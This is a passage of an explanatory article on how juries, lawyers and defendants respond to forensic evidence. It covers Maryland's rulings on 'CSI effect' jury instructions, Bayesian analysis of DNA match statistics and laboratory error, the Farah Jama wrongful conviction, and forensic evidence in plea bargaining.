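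Massachusetts judges have asked about the same belief in less suggestive words. In a 2011 case, one version of the question was whether jurors would "feel required to return a verdict of not guilty" if there was no scientific evidence. The state's highest court allowed the question but warned trial judges against wording that implied guilt.

### Explaining why nothing was found

Prosecutors also call witnesses to explain a lack of physical evidence. A technician might testify that she dusted a room for fingerprints and found none, so that the defence cannot suggest that the police were too lazy to look. Lawyers call this "negative evidence", and courts give prosecutors wide latitude to present it. In a 2007 murder case, a federal appeals court allowed crime scene photographs that might otherwise have been too prejudicial, because they helped to explain why the government had so little physical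 evidence.

Testimony explaining an absence of forensic evidence takes time, and it became potentially more expensive after the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts*, which may require many more forensic witnesses to appear in person. It may also sway jurors too much. Cole and Dioso-Villa describe an experiment in which Gwen Jenkins and Regina Schuller gave mock jurors a sexual assault case involving a suspected date-rape drug. Tests had found no drug, which should help the defence, but testimony explaining the absence "completely negated" the effect of that result.

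Jurors should usually give a negative drug test some weight. Suppose a test detects the drug in 60 per cent of people who have been given it and never gives a false positive. A negative result then has a probability of 40 per cent if the complainant was drugged and 100 per cent if she wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so the odds that she was drugged should fall by more than half. An expert who testifies that the drug often disappears before testing is explaining why the test misses 40 per cent of people who were drugged, and jurors who then ignore the result have overcorrected.

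### Telling jurors what the state need not do

The most disputed practice is a judge's instruction to jurors about missing evidence. Maryland judges commonly used a five-sentence version. They told jurors that they could consider the state's failure to use a technique and should weigh "all of the evidence or lack of evidence", but that the law did not require the state to use any particular technique or test. They ended by reminding jurors that the state had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

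Lawyers call this an "anti-CSI effect" instruction, although it is older than the programme. In 1992 a federal appeals court approved a very similar one in a case where a man was accused of throwing away a gun while police chased him and nobody had checked the gun for fingerprints.

Prosecutors point out that the instruction is legally correct. Laboratories can't test everything, and with every new technique, the defence can criticise the police for not using it. Some defence lawyers not only point out that a test wasn't run but also imply that the state had a duty to run it, or that the result would have cleared their client. Jurors who believe them might acquit for a bad reason.

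Critics answer that when a judge tells jurors the state didn't need a test, this can lower the burden of proof, because jurors may conclude that they shouldn't hold the lack of one against the state. A defence lawyer can argue otherwise, but jurors give more weight to what the judge tells them.

Missing evidence can be a sound reason for doubt in two ways. If investigators looked for something a guilty person would probably have left and found nothing, that is evidence of innocence, much like a negative drug test. If they never looked, jurors have only the remaining evidence, which may be too weak to convict. Maryland's courts had long allowed the defence to comment when the state failed to use a "well-known, readily available, and superior method of proof".

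Federal appeals courts have mostly approved these instructions, and the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, still had one among its model instructions in 2020. In 2009 the Ohio State Bar Association went further, with a warning that names *CSI*, *Law & Order* and *Perry Mason* and tells jurors to put aside anything they learned about the legal system from television. Massachusetts's highest court was more cautious. In a murder trial where lawyers on both sides kept mentioning *CSI*, it thought the judge was right to caution the jury at the time. But it called it undesirable to repeat in the final instructions that "this is real life and not *CSI*", because courts should trust jurors to know the difference.

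### The Maryland decisions

Maryland's courts have examined the instruction unusually closely. They first approved it in a case that had little to do with laboratories. An undercover detective in Baltimore said he had bought two capsules of heroin from Willie Evans and another man. The detective was the only eyewitness to the sale, he had not recorded it although the police had recording equipment, and nobody recovered the marked money. Evans's lawyer told the jury there were no "cross-checks of reliability".

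In *Willie Evans v. State of Maryland*, Davis (2007) upheld the conviction, writing for the state's intermediate appeals court. He thought the defence's "robust and vehement" closing arguments justified the instruction, and that the trial judge had properly connected it to reasonable doubt. He warned that it would be improper if it dominated the judge's instructions as a whole and its connection to reasonable doubt was unclear. His approval wasn't binding, because Evans's lawyer had failed to object at trial, but judges relied on it for the next four years.

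One of them was the judge who tried Amardo Atkins. Atkins had cut three people in a fight, and said he had defended himself with a small pocketknife and then thrown it into a pond. Police took a foot-long knife from his bedroom. The prosecutor told the jury that this was the weapon, although nobody had tested it. The defence lawyer got a detective to agree that the crime laboratory could sometimes find invisible blood or skin cells, and that he had not asked it to check the knife. The judge then gave the five-sentence instruction, and the jury convicted Atkins.

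The Court of Appeals reversed the conviction in August 2011. Writing for the majority, Greene reasoned that the large knife was central to the state's answer to the self-defence claim, and that the judge had in effect told jurors to ignore the lack of evidence connecting it to the fight. The defence had made a brief and accurate point that needed no correction. Greene advised judges to tell jurors, if anything, that the state may prove its case by whatever means it chooses, without listing what it need not do.

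Harrell agreed with the result but not with this emphasis on wording. He thought the same sentences could be proper if the defence had overreached, for instance by claiming that the law required a particular test. Three months later he wrote the majority opinion in *Kenneth Gerald Stabb v. State of Maryland* (2011).

A jury had convicted Stabb of sexually assaulting a seven-year-old girl. The defence asked why nobody had given her a forensic examination. A social worker explained that the girl had not reported penetration, and that she had bathed and changed her clothes before their interview several days later. The judge gave the instruction before the closing arguments, without waiting to hear whether the defence would exaggerate the importance of the missing examination, which it never did. Harrell thought the prosecution's explanation had been the right response, and the court ordered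 a new trial.

Harrell also checked whether new research justified the instruction. In one study, 217 students watched a recorded trial, and those who watched more forensic television were more sceptical of the prosecution's scientific evidence but no more likely to reach a different verdict. A doctoral dissertation linked crime drama to expecting forensic evidence in every trial and to believing it infallible. A study of how students responded to the science in an episode of *The Simpsons* was barely relevant to verdicts. Harrell concluded that the research was inconsistent, and that judges should use the instruction only to correct overreaching by the defence. The court might reconsider if researchers established that the effect existed and how large it was.

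It was reasonable to demand proof of a CSI effect before giving jurors a warning that could hurt a defendant. But such proof would not have settled whether to give the warning, because jurors who expect too much science might still take it as permission to overlook a real gap in the evidence. Researchers would have to vary the warning to test this, and the studies Harrell reviewed were about television viewing.

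A judge doesn't need a theory about how television affects jurors to correct a lawyer who says that the law requires DNA evidence. Yet according to a summary of *Emmanuel Ford Robinson v. State of Maryland* (2014), the Maryland Court of Appeals limits the jury instruction to correcting material misstatements of law and also requires "legal and empirical proof" of a CSI effect. Taken literally, the second requirement would prevent judges from giving the instruction without such proof, even to correct an obvious mistake.

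The court returned to the subject in April 2021, with McDonald's opinion in *Devon Jordan Taylor v. State of Maryland*. In 2008 a stranger had broken into a student's flat and robbed her. A month later she picked Taylor's photograph from a set, and no other evidence connected him to the crime. The intruder had been wearing a T-shirt round his neck, but officers who saw a T-shirt and shoes in a nearby field had not collected them.

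The trial judge told jurors that one eyewitness could be enough to convict, and immediately added that the state did not have to offer scientific evidence "such as DNA, fingerprinting, blood typing, fiber analysis, hair follicle analysis". He left out the sentences about a lack of evidence and reasonable doubt that had accompanied the instruction in the earlier cases. After an hour, the jury reported that it was evenly split. The judge asked it to keep trying, and two hours later it convicted Taylor, who received 30 years in prison.

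The intermediate court had called the instruction a harmless mistake because the identification alone was enough to support a conviction. McDonald replied that the court had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the mistake had not influenced the verdict. The state argued that tests in the flat would probably have found only traces of the victim. McDonald accepted that this might be true but said it was an argument for the jury.

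In *Joseph Leon Hall, Jr. v. State of Maryland* (2014), in an opinion by Watts, the court had let a carjacking conviction stand despite a similar mistake, but Hall had testified that he met the victim and drove her car. Taylor had admitted nothing, and the jurors had clearly found the case difficult. The court ordered a new trial for Taylor by five votes to two. The dissenters, including Watts, thought Taylor's lawyer had not properly explained his objection. They did not defend the instruction.

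## Do jurors give DNA evidence too much weight?

The Maryland cases were about forensic evidence that the prosecution didn't have. When it does have a DNA match, the worry is that jurors will convict whatever else they hear. People trust DNA more than almost any other evidence, and juries convict far more often when they hear about a match. But in most experiments, mock jurors have given match statistics less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

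### How accurate people think DNA is

People rank DNA first in nearly every survey about forensic evidence. Joel Lieberman and colleagues reported in 2008 that students and jurors rated DNA about 95 per cent reliable and fingerprints about 90 per cent. People who trusted DNA more before the trial were also more likely to convict. In a 2011 study by Valerie Hans and colleagues, 95 per cent of people from a jury pool considered DNA evidence very or extremely reliable, compared with 25 per cent for eyewitnesses.

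*Beliefs about error rates and human judgment in forensic science* (Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie, 2019) reviews both surveys and reports the answers of 101 Australians to a similar question. On average, they thought DNA analysis was 90 per cent accurate, and the amount of crime television they watched made no detectable difference to their estimates. Americans surveyed for *Public beliefs about the accuracy and importance of forensic evidence* (Kaplan, Ling and Cuellar, 2020) put its accuracy at 83 per cent. These lower figures don't show that trust is falling, because the researchers asked different kinds of people different questions.

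People express much less trust when a researcher asks about each step of the work. The Australians estimated the chance of an error at each of six stages, from collecting the evidence to presenting it in court, and their averages ranged from 39 to 45 per cent. If those estimates are taken literally and the stages are independent, only about one case in 25 would be free of error. The Americans thought an error could occur about half the time at each stage.

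Someone who believed this wouldn't call DNA 90 per cent accurate unless they thought most of the mistakes were harmless. The stage questions covered forensic science in general, though, not just DNA, and the slider for each answer started at 50 per cent, which may have pulled the estimates up. But *Forensic Science* (Kaplan-Damary, Jonathan-Zamir and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,342 Israelis, found a similar split without a slider. Almost half agreed that forensics always identifies the guilty person, yet at every stage at least a third thought there was a lot of error. So people do have doubts about forensic work, but they may not think of them unless asked.

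It is also unclear what people mean by "90 per cent accurate". Suppose they mean that a laboratory reports a match for nine in ten people who are the source and one in ten who aren't. The likelihood ratio would then be only 9, which is presumably far too pessimistic for a clean sample from one person. In *Forensic science evidence*, Martire, Ballantyne and colleagues (2019) asked 674 lay people about false positives. Across a range of forensic disciplines, people seemed to err in the other direction, underestimating false positives and overestimating reliability, although nobody knows the true rate for many of those disciplines.

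Nearly 40 per cent of respondents to the American survey thought forensic evidence was enough to convict even if other evidence suggested that the defendant was not guilty. This is more worrying than any of the percentages above. Convicting on this basis can be reasonable when a strong match contradicts a hesitant eyewitness, but as a general rule it would leave a defendant with almost no way to challenge a mistaken match.

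### DNA and convictions in court

Michael Briody compared Queensland court cases with and without DNA evidence. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials*, he found that juries were 23 times more likely to convict in homicide cases with DNA evidence, and 33 times more likely in sexual assault cases.

These figures are almost certainly ratios of odds rather than probabilities. If juries were literally 23 times more likely to convict with DNA evidence, they could have convicted in at most about 4 per cent of the homicide cases without it. If juries convicted in half the homicide trials without DNA evidence, multiplying the odds by 23 would give a conviction rate of about 96 per cent in the trials with it.

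That is still an enormous difference, but much of it may come from the cases rather than the jurors. DNA testing clears some innocent suspects before trial, so defendants who go to trial with a DNA match are more often guilty. Police may also test more thoroughly when they already have a good suspect. Plea bargaining could work in the opposite direction by removing the strongest DNA cases before trial. Researchers can adjust only for what the case files record, which doesn't include whether the defendant was actually guilty.

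In interviews with jurors from six trials in New South Wales, some admitted that they had struggled to understand the DNA evidence but had convicted anyway. This is another reason for concern, though a juror can be right to rely on an expert without following the science, as patients do with doctors.

The mock-jury study in *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials* avoids most of these problems. In it, 470 Australians watched an online simulation of a homicide trial, adapted from a real transcript, in which the non-DNA evidence was weak. One group heard that the DNA tests were inconclusive, and 21 per cent of them convicted. The others heard an expert testify to a match with a random match probability of one in a billion, and 59 per cent convicted.

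The match multiplied the odds of conviction by about five, compared with 23 in Briody's study. The two figures come from very different cases, but one would expect this gap if some of Briody's effect arose because defendants were more likely to be guilty in cases with DNA evidence. Four in ten of the people who heard "one in a billion" still acquitted. The defence had raised the possibility of transferred DNA and of technical and human errors, and many of these people evidently took those possibilities seriously.

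### The conviction of Farah Jama

In July 2006, staff at a nightclub in suburban Melbourne found a woman unconscious in a locked toilet cubicle. She remembered no assault, but a doctor took swabs in case someone had drugged and raped her. The laboratory matched DNA on the swabs to Farah Jama, a young Somali-born man whose profile was in the police database.

Jama said he had never been to the nightclub and had spent that evening at home with his family, at the bedside of his seriously ill father. The club was holding an event for people over 28. Jama was well under that age, and no witness remembered seeing him there. Only the DNA connected him to the woman. In 2008 a jury convicted him of rape, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

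Jama had served more than a year when it emerged that the same doctor had examined another woman in the same hospital unit about a day earlier. That woman had had sexual contact with Jama, and the police had taken his DNA while investigating the encounter but never charged him. Some of his DNA had almost certainly passed from her examination to the later one. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in December 2009.

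The state government asked Frank Vincent, a retired appeal judge, to find out what had gone wrong. He concluded in 2010 that there had probably been no rape. In his view, everyone involved had considered the DNA evidence so powerful that none of the usual safeguards against a wrongful conviction had worked. The jurors were the last of these, after the police, the prosecutors and the defence. Nobody had told them about the earlier examination, but they had heard how little other evidence there was against Jama and how improbable the prosecution's account was.

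The DNA was his, so the match itself was correct, and even the smallest random match probability would not have protected him. One case, however clear, can't show how often juries make this mistake.

### How errors limit the value of a match

A small risk of error can matter far more than a tiny random match probability. Thompson and Newman give a formula for combining them. Leaving out the possibility that someone planted the evidence, and assuming that the laboratory never misses a true match, it is:

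likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [RMP + FPR × (1 − RMP)]

RMP is the random match probability and FPR is the false positive rate. The part in square brackets is the chance that the laboratory would report a match for an innocent man, either because he has the same profile by coincidence or because he doesn't and the laboratory reports a match by mistake.

Suppose the random match probability is one in a billion and the false positive rate is one in 1,000. The false positive rate is assumed for this example, not measured. The bracket comes to just over 0.001, so the likelihood ratio is about 1,000 instead of a billion. If the other evidence leaves prior odds of 1 to 10,000 that the defendant is the source, multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent.

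Counting people gives the same answer. If the laboratory tested 10,000 innocent men and the man who left the DNA, it would report about ten false matches and one true one, so the defendant would be one of about eleven men with a match.

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the defendant is the source, at prior odds of 1 to 10,000 |
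|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 billion | 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 million | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 9% |

In the bottom row, a more discriminating DNA test that lowered the random match probability from one in a billion to one in a trillion would still leave the likelihood ratio at about 1,000. The prior odds matter a great deal, however. If the other evidence had already made it 50 per cent likely that the defendant was the source, the same match would raise that probability to 99.9 per cent.

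Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003) warn of the "false positive fallacy" in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*. A juror who hears that the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 comparisons may conclude that there is a 99.9 per cent chance that this match is right. In the paper's example, the actual chance is only 9 per cent. Thompson and his colleagues think that ignoring or underestimating false positives is particularly dangerous when the police found the suspect by searching a database or testing large numbers of people, since there may then be little other evidence against him.

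The formula needs care in database cases, though. A false positive rate of one in 1,000 can't apply separately to every profile in a database of a million people, because each search would then return about a thousand false matches. A contaminated crime sample will usually match one particular person or nobody. A juror needs to know how likely the laboratory would have been to report *this* man's profile if he were innocent. That chance was minute for most people in the Victorian database, but much higher for Jama, because his DNA had been in the same hospital unit the day before. The encounter that brought it there was also why the police had his profile.

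### Why experiments find too little weight

If the error rate is as high as one in 1,000, a juror who takes "one in a billion" at face value would overestimate the strength of the evidence by a factor of a million. Mock jurors rarely seem to take it at face value. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) reviews earlier experiments, which usually found that people gave a match less weight than Bayes' rule would. Thompson and Schumann (1987) found this in two experiments on statistical evidence. In *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, Nance and Morris found that members of an Illinois jury pool also tended to undervalue match evidence.

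The response scales are probably part of the explanation, as Thompson and colleagues suspected. Nance and Morris used a random match probability of one in 40,000, so someone who starts at 50 per cent and ignores the possibility of error should finish at 99.9975 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 100, this person can overestimate by at most 0.0025 points but underestimate by dozens. Even if people were equally prone to both mistakes, their average would be too low.

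The response scale made a large difference in Thompson and Newman's experiment. Participants who ticked a box on the 17-step scale reacted to the forensic evidence as if its likelihood ratio were between 10 and 100. Those who wrote down the odds of guilt before and after hearing the evidence typically multiplied them by only 1.5, although their own estimates of the risk of error implied they should have multiplied them by about 98. Most of them wrote numbers with one or two digits, perhaps because people rarely need to express odds as large as 40,000 to 1.

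Thompson and colleagues also suspected that jurors had doubts that researchers' calculations left out. In *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence* (Schklar and Diamond, 1999), 219 psychology students read about a sexual assault trial with a DNA match. They gave the match less weight than Bayes' rule required, but how much they gave it depended partly on their existing beliefs about laboratory errors and deliberate tampering. A juror who thinks the police plant evidence in one case in a hundred can reasonably give little weight to a one-in-a-billion figure for the chance of a coincidental match.

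Thompson and Newman's results fit this explanation. Before the incriminating evidence, the typical participant put the chance of guilt at one in 1,000. A DNA match then moved people up by about two steps on the 17-step scale, as if the likelihood ratio were about 100. Half of those participants had heard an expert describe evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million. Their reaction was far too small by the expert's number, but about right given their own beliefs about coincidence, laboratory error and planted evidence. In contrast, people undervalued shoeprints even by their own estimates.

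This makes jurors look quite sensible, but other results suggest that an impressive number can lead them to overlook possible errors. Kaye and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Jonathan Koehler and others that used a random match probability of one in a billion and a laboratory error rate of either 2 per cent or one in 1,000. Mock jurors who heard only the random match probability convicted twice as often as those who received figures that took laboratory error into account. If jurors had already been allowing for errors of that size, hearing about them should have made little difference.

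Thompson and Newman's participants also let the random match probability influence unrelated beliefs. The expert told them that his figure was only the chance of a coincidental match. Yet those who heard that the DNA profile or shoeprint was rarer thought that a laboratory error and a frame-up were both less likely.

People also have trouble combining the two risks when they know both. Schklar and Diamond gave some students a random match probability of one in a billion and a laboratory error rate of 2 per cent, and gave others the same two numbers swapped. Either way, the chance of incriminating an innocent man is about 2 per cent, because the smaller risk adds almost nothing to the larger one. The students tended to combine the numbers incorrectly. Averaging them gives about 1 per cent, which is close, but multiplying them gives one in 50 billion.

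Thompson and colleagues studied when people give DNA evidence too much weight. In the version with members of a county jury pool, the random match probability was one in a trillion. Overall, people's judgments were roughly what Bayes' rule required. They rightly became more cautious as the risk of a falsely reported match rose, but not enough, and they overvalued the DNA evidence when that risk was high compared with the random match probability.

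Koehler's *When Are People Persuaded by DNA Match Statistics?* (2001) suggests that people often weigh a match by whether they can imagine somebody else who would match, rather than by calculating. "0.1 per cent" and "one in 1,000" are the same number, but "one in 1,000" brings to mind an actual person, and in a city of a million it is easy to think of a thousand people who would match. People gave a match significantly less weight when the wording made such others easier to picture. Because the evidence is identical, at least one of the two reactions must be wrong, whatever the laboratory's error rate.

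The findings that jurors give DNA evidence too much weight and that they give it too little therefore conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a juror assumes that DNA evidence is strong, with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, and adjusts that only slightly for the details of the case. He will give much too little weight to a one-in-a-billion match from a laboratory that never errs. If the laboratory errs 2 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 50, and he will give the match 20 times too much weight. Most experiments have resembled the first situation, which is one reason they found that jurors gave the evidence too little weight.

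### Mistakes that favour the defence

Most of these experiments used short written summaries, often with students. Kaye, Hans and colleagues instead recruited 480 people who had come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty. The participants watched a 70-minute filmed trial and then deliberated in 60 juries of eight.

The trial was about a bank robbery. The robber had thrown away a sweatshirt with two hairs in its hood, and an FBI analyst testified that their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. Mitochondria are small structures in the cell with their own DNA. A single cell has hundreds or thousands of them, so laboratories can test samples too small for ordinary DNA analysis. But people inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and everyone in the same maternal line normally shares it, so a match is much weaker evidence than an ordinary DNA match.

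The analyst said only one white man in 5,072 would match, which excluded 99.98 per cent of them and left about six in the local area. A geneticist called by the defence replied that the FBI does not exclude people whose DNA differs at a single position either. By her count, ten in 5,072 would match, or about 57 local men. About two-thirds of the jurors accepted this fairly technical point after deliberating.

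Many jurors then gave the DNA evidence too little weight, which favoured the defendant. Forty per cent agreed that it was entirely worthless because other people could have left the hairs. By the geneticist's figures, the test had narrowed the possible sources from roughly 29,000 white men to 57, a likelihood ratio of about 500. If the other evidence had left prior odds of 1 to 50, the match would raise the probability to about 91 per cent, before allowing for laboratory error.

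The opposite mistake, treating the random match probability as the chance that the defendant is innocent, was harder to measure. Nearly half the jurors agreed that there was about a 1 per cent chance that someone else had committed the robbery, but they might have reached that figure by weighing all the evidence. Among jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99 per cent of people, 55 per cent gave the 1 per cent answer, compared with 39 per cent of those who didn't accept it and so had no 1 per cent figure to misinterpret. Kaye and colleagues used the difference, 16 per cent, as a rough estimate of how common the mistake was.

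The comparison between 40 and 16 per cent isn't quite fair, because jurors heard the defence lawyer in the film argue that the match was irrelevant, while the prosecutor carefully avoided the opposite fallacy. In earlier experiments, between 7 and 17 per cent dismissed a match as irrelevant. The juries' discussions were also more sensible than their questionnaire answers. Few jurors called the match worthless, and one pointed out that the 57 men were not all six feet tall with a scarred face.

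The jurors were clearly not overawed by the DNA evidence, since 242 voted to convict and 216 to acquit after deliberating. Some doubted whether a database of about 5,000 people could represent the country, or the town. In their account of the whole project, *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) report that jurors also worried about contamination, in the laboratory and elsewhere. The defence lawyer had asked the FBI analyst about contamination but never argued that it had happened.

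Jurors may not be as sceptical in a trial with ordinary DNA. They can easily imagine six or 57 other men who would match, but with a random match probability of one in a billion, there may be nobody else in the country who would. The defence in this trial also had its own expert, whose effect on jurors is a separate question.

In Thompson and Newman's experiment, which included no defence expert, mistakes in both directions were common. Sixty-four per cent of participants accepted at least one statement that confused the strength of the match with the probability that the defendant was its source, and 49 per cent accepted the claim that the evidence had little value because many others could match. These figures add up to 113 per cent, so at least one participant in eight accepted both. Participants rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7.

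### When trust becomes over-trust

A juror can convict mainly because of a DNA match without trusting it too much. Researchers have found that jurors, students and judges typically want guilt to be about 80 to 90 per cent probable before they convict, and the Australian mock jurors tended to want 95. Suppose a juror wants 95 per cent, or posterior odds of 19 to 1, and the likelihood ratio is 1,000 because of the assumed error rate. The prior odds then have to be at least 19 to 1,000, or about 1 to 53. The match is therefore enough if the other evidence narrows the field to a few dozen equally likely men and the person who left the DNA must be the criminal. A juror who convicts when thousands of men remain is trusting the match too much.

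The prosecution can meet that requirement with fairly modest evidence. A defendant who knew the victim, lived nearby and has no alibi may well be one of a few dozen plausible suspects. This is probably why trusting DNA so often leads to the right verdict, even among jurors who couldn't explain what a random match probability is. Ignoring the other evidence is most dangerous when a database search produced the suspect and all of that evidence points away from him. Nearly 40 per cent of the Americans surveyed seemed willing to ignore it.

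It is harder to say that jurors over-trust DNA evidence when nobody has measured the error rate. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no proper experiments have established how often DNA testing goes wrong through contamination, mislabelling or the interpretation of mixed samples, which now often involves software. Jurors can't be blamed for failing to consider an unknown error rate. But the random match probability doesn't account for these errors, and an expert who gives only that number invites jurors to treat the risk of them as zero.

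Even a well-measured laboratory error rate might not have prevented Jama's conviction, because the mistake almost certainly happened in a hospital. To detect it, jurors would have needed to know whom else the doctor had examined. Without that, their best protection was to ask how he could have entered a nightclub, raped a woman in a locked cubicle and left without anyone seeing him.

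## Does technical evidence lead people to plead guilty?

Farah Jama had a trial, but most people convicted in American courts plead guilty, often before anyone has checked the evidence against them. In the 2025 fiscal year, defendants pleaded guilty in 97.7 per cent of the 66,662 federal cases in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. More than a third were immigration cases, which almost never go to trial, but without them the share is still about 96.5 per cent. Even in murder cases, three in four defendants pleaded guilty. *Plea Decision-Making By Attorneys And Judges* (Redlich, Bushway and Norris, 2016) puts the share of convictions that come from pleas at 94 to 97 per cent for state and federal courts combined.

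### Guessing what a jury would do

Suppose a defendant cares only about how long he will spend in prison. If he thinks a jury is 60 per cent likely to convict him, and expects a ten-year sentence if it does, his average sentence from going to trial is six years. He should accept any plea offer shorter than that. Legal scholars call this bargaining in the "shadow of the trial".

The 60 per cent is the chance that jurors will convict him, which may have little to do with whether he is guilty. An innocent man can know that a test is wrong and still plead guilty because he expects jurors to believe it. His lawyer may expect this too, and both may be mistaken. *Forensics and Fallibility* (2016) argues that practising lawyers may misjudge both the strength of forensic evidence and how jurors will weigh it. Mock jurors have often given DNA matches too little weight, but a defendant may still plead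 guilty on the advice of a lawyer who expects them to give too much.

The sentence discount determines how much the jury's expected reaction matters. Pleading guilty means less prison on average when the probability of conviction at trial is higher than the offered sentence divided by the trial sentence. If the offer is half the trial sentence, that threshold is 50 per cent. If it is a tenth, the threshold is 10 per cent, so even a defendant with a 15 per cent chance of conviction has a reason to plead guilty.

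Detention before trial adds to the pressure. For someone who can't pay bail, the expected time in custody if he refuses the offer is roughly:

expected time = p × S + (1 − p) × D

Here p is the probability of conviction, S is the sentence after trial, and D is the time the defendant would spend in jail awaiting trial, assuming that time counts towards any sentence. If the offer is 30 days and the trial is 90 days away, pleading guilty gets him out sooner even if he is sure to be acquitted.

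But refusing a plea offer doesn't always lead to a trial. *The Unrealized Promise of Forensic Science* (Anderson, Matthies and colleagues, 2021) cites federal figures for 2009, when a quarter of felony cases in the 75 largest American counties ended in dismissal. Defendants also care about more than prison time. They can lose their jobs if convicted, and some innocent people won't admit to a crime on any terms.

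Real pleas fit this model only loosely. Redlich and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which the model worked well for defendants on average but failed to explain individual cases. According to *Forensics and Fallibility*, the defendant's criminal record, bail status and ability to help in other prosecutions often matter far more than the evidence of guilt. Pressures unrelated to the case can matter too. ASU News' *ASU research finds greater likelihood of false guilty pleas during pandemic* (2021) mentions a study in which many defence lawyers had clients who pleaded guilty solely because of the pandemic.

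### What court records show

If forensic evidence persuades people to plead guilty, cases that have it should end in pleas more often. In *The Role and Impact of Forensic Evidence in the Criminal Justice Process*, Peterson, Sommers and colleagues (2010) looked for this pattern in 4,205 crimes reported in 2003 in Los Angeles County and four parts of Indiana. Among robbery cases, 68 per cent of those with crime scene evidence ended in a plea, compared with 36 per cent of those without. Assault cases with physical evidence went to trial more often than those without, but the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other features of the case.

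A later article on the same sample, *Effect of Forensic Evidence on Criminal Justice Case Processing* (2013), reports that forensic evidence predicted charges, convictions at trial and sentence length. Guilty pleas were the only outcome on which it had no general effect.

Forensic evidence may still affect plea bargaining. Strong evidence should make a defendant more willing to accept an offer, but it also gives the prosecutor less reason to make a generous one. One prosecutor told Anderson and colleagues that with DNA evidence "we have the upper hand" and needn't concede much. Strong evidence could therefore lead to longer sentences in plea deals without changing the number of pleas.

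Most pleas come before any laboratory result. In the five counties that Anderson and colleagues studied, laboratories had finished a DNA test before 6.8 per cent of pleas and 21.8 per cent of trials. After adjustment, cases with DNA testing were about 24 percentage points less likely to end in a plea, but prosecutors often order tests because a trial is coming. Cases with a match in the national DNA database were about 27 percentage points more likely to end in a plea. Neither figure shows how the evidence affected anyone's decision.

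Forensic evidence can influence a suspect before anyone has tested it. Detectives told researchers that they used forensic evidence as leverage to get confessions before a laboratory had analysed it, and sometimes when there was none. A suspect who believes that laboratories are nearly infallible is presumably easier to bluff, and a confession makes a guilty plea more likely.

### How lawyers respond to a match

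In an experiment, Redlich and colleagues gave 1,585 defence lawyers, prosecutors and judges an invented armed robbery. The victim's credit cards always lay five feet from where police arrested the defendant. The researchers then varied whether there was a DNA match, an eyewitness identification or a confession. Each made defence lawyers more likely to choose a plea over a trial:

| Evidence | Defence lawyers choosing a plea without it | With it |
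|---|---|---|
| DNA match | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Eyewitness identification | 72.7% | 91.2% |
| Confession | 77.3% | 86.9% |

DNA clearly mattered, but less than an eyewitness. The public considers DNA much more accurate, so lawyers may have been thinking about what persuades jurors, or the DNA may have added less to this particular case. The DNA match made no significant difference to the choices of prosecutors or judges, most of whom favoured a plea with or without it.

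The plea discounts help to explain why so many defence lawyers chose a plea even without a DNA match. On average, the lawyers put the chance of conviction at 64 per cent, and the longest plea sentence they would accept was about 67 per cent shorter than the harshest sentence they expected after a trial. Measured against that harshest sentence, such a plea breaks even when the chance of conviction is about 33 per cent, well below the lawyers' estimate. A DNA match reduced the discount by about six percentage points.

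Anderson and colleagues varied the strength of the forensic evidence in an experiment with 56 prosecutors and 55 defence lawyers. The lawyers read about a robber who had broken a display case. Some read that blood on the case fully matched the defendant's DNA, others that it partly matched, and others that glass on the defendant's sleeve was consistent with glass from the display case. Defence lawyers rated their likelihood of recommending a three-year plea at 6.6 out of 10 for the full match and 4.2 for both the partial match and the glass, so they weren't simply deferring to the word "DNA".

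With the full match, prosecutors put their chance of winning before a jury at 80 per cent on average, while defence lawyers put theirs at 42 per cent. These add up to 122 per cent, so at least one side was too confident. With the glass, the total was 132 per cent. Such misjudgments matter because a defendant will usually rely on his lawyer's estimate.

Neither experiment can show that people trusted the evidence too much, because its error rate wasn't known. The lawyers also didn't know whether the fictional defendant was guilty, and they had no client insisting he was innocent.

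### When the innocent plead

To study false pleas, researchers need participants who know they are innocent. In one design, each student works on problems alongside an actor, who persuades some of the students to cheat. The researcher then accuses every student of cheating and offers a deal resembling a plea bargain.

Advice has a large effect on whether innocent participants plead guilty. *Reject the Offer* describes an experiment by Henderson and Levett (2018) in which 35 per cent of innocent students pleaded guilty without advice, 58 per cent did when an adviser recommended it, and only 4 per cent did when the adviser recommended a hearing. A lawyer who trusts a faulty test could therefore do great harm even to a client who knows the test is wrong. The percentages may not carry over to court, though, because students facing a university penalty have less to lose than defendants facing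 prison.

In another cheating experiment, the probability of conviction affected plea rates only among the innocent, as you would expect if innocent people hold out until they think nobody will believe them. A harsher penalty for losing at the hearing made no significant difference, which fits less well with the idea that people weigh the lighter penalty for pleading guilty against the risk of losing.

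The kind of evidence also affects whether people plead guilty. In *Confession evidence results in more true and false guilty pleas than eyewitness*, DiFava, Bettens and colleagues (2024) assigned 239 adults to be guilty or innocent of a mock theft and confronted them with either a confession or an eyewitness. The confession led to more guilty pleas than the eyewitness in both groups, but it didn't change how likely participants thought a conviction was. People may find some evidence harder to contest even when they don't consciously think it makes conviction more likely.

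None of these experiments confronted innocent people with a laboratory result or a software match. The most useful experiment would do so while varying how reliable participants and their advisers believed the evidence was. For now, the claim that trust in technical evidence causes false pleas depends on combining these findings with actual cases.

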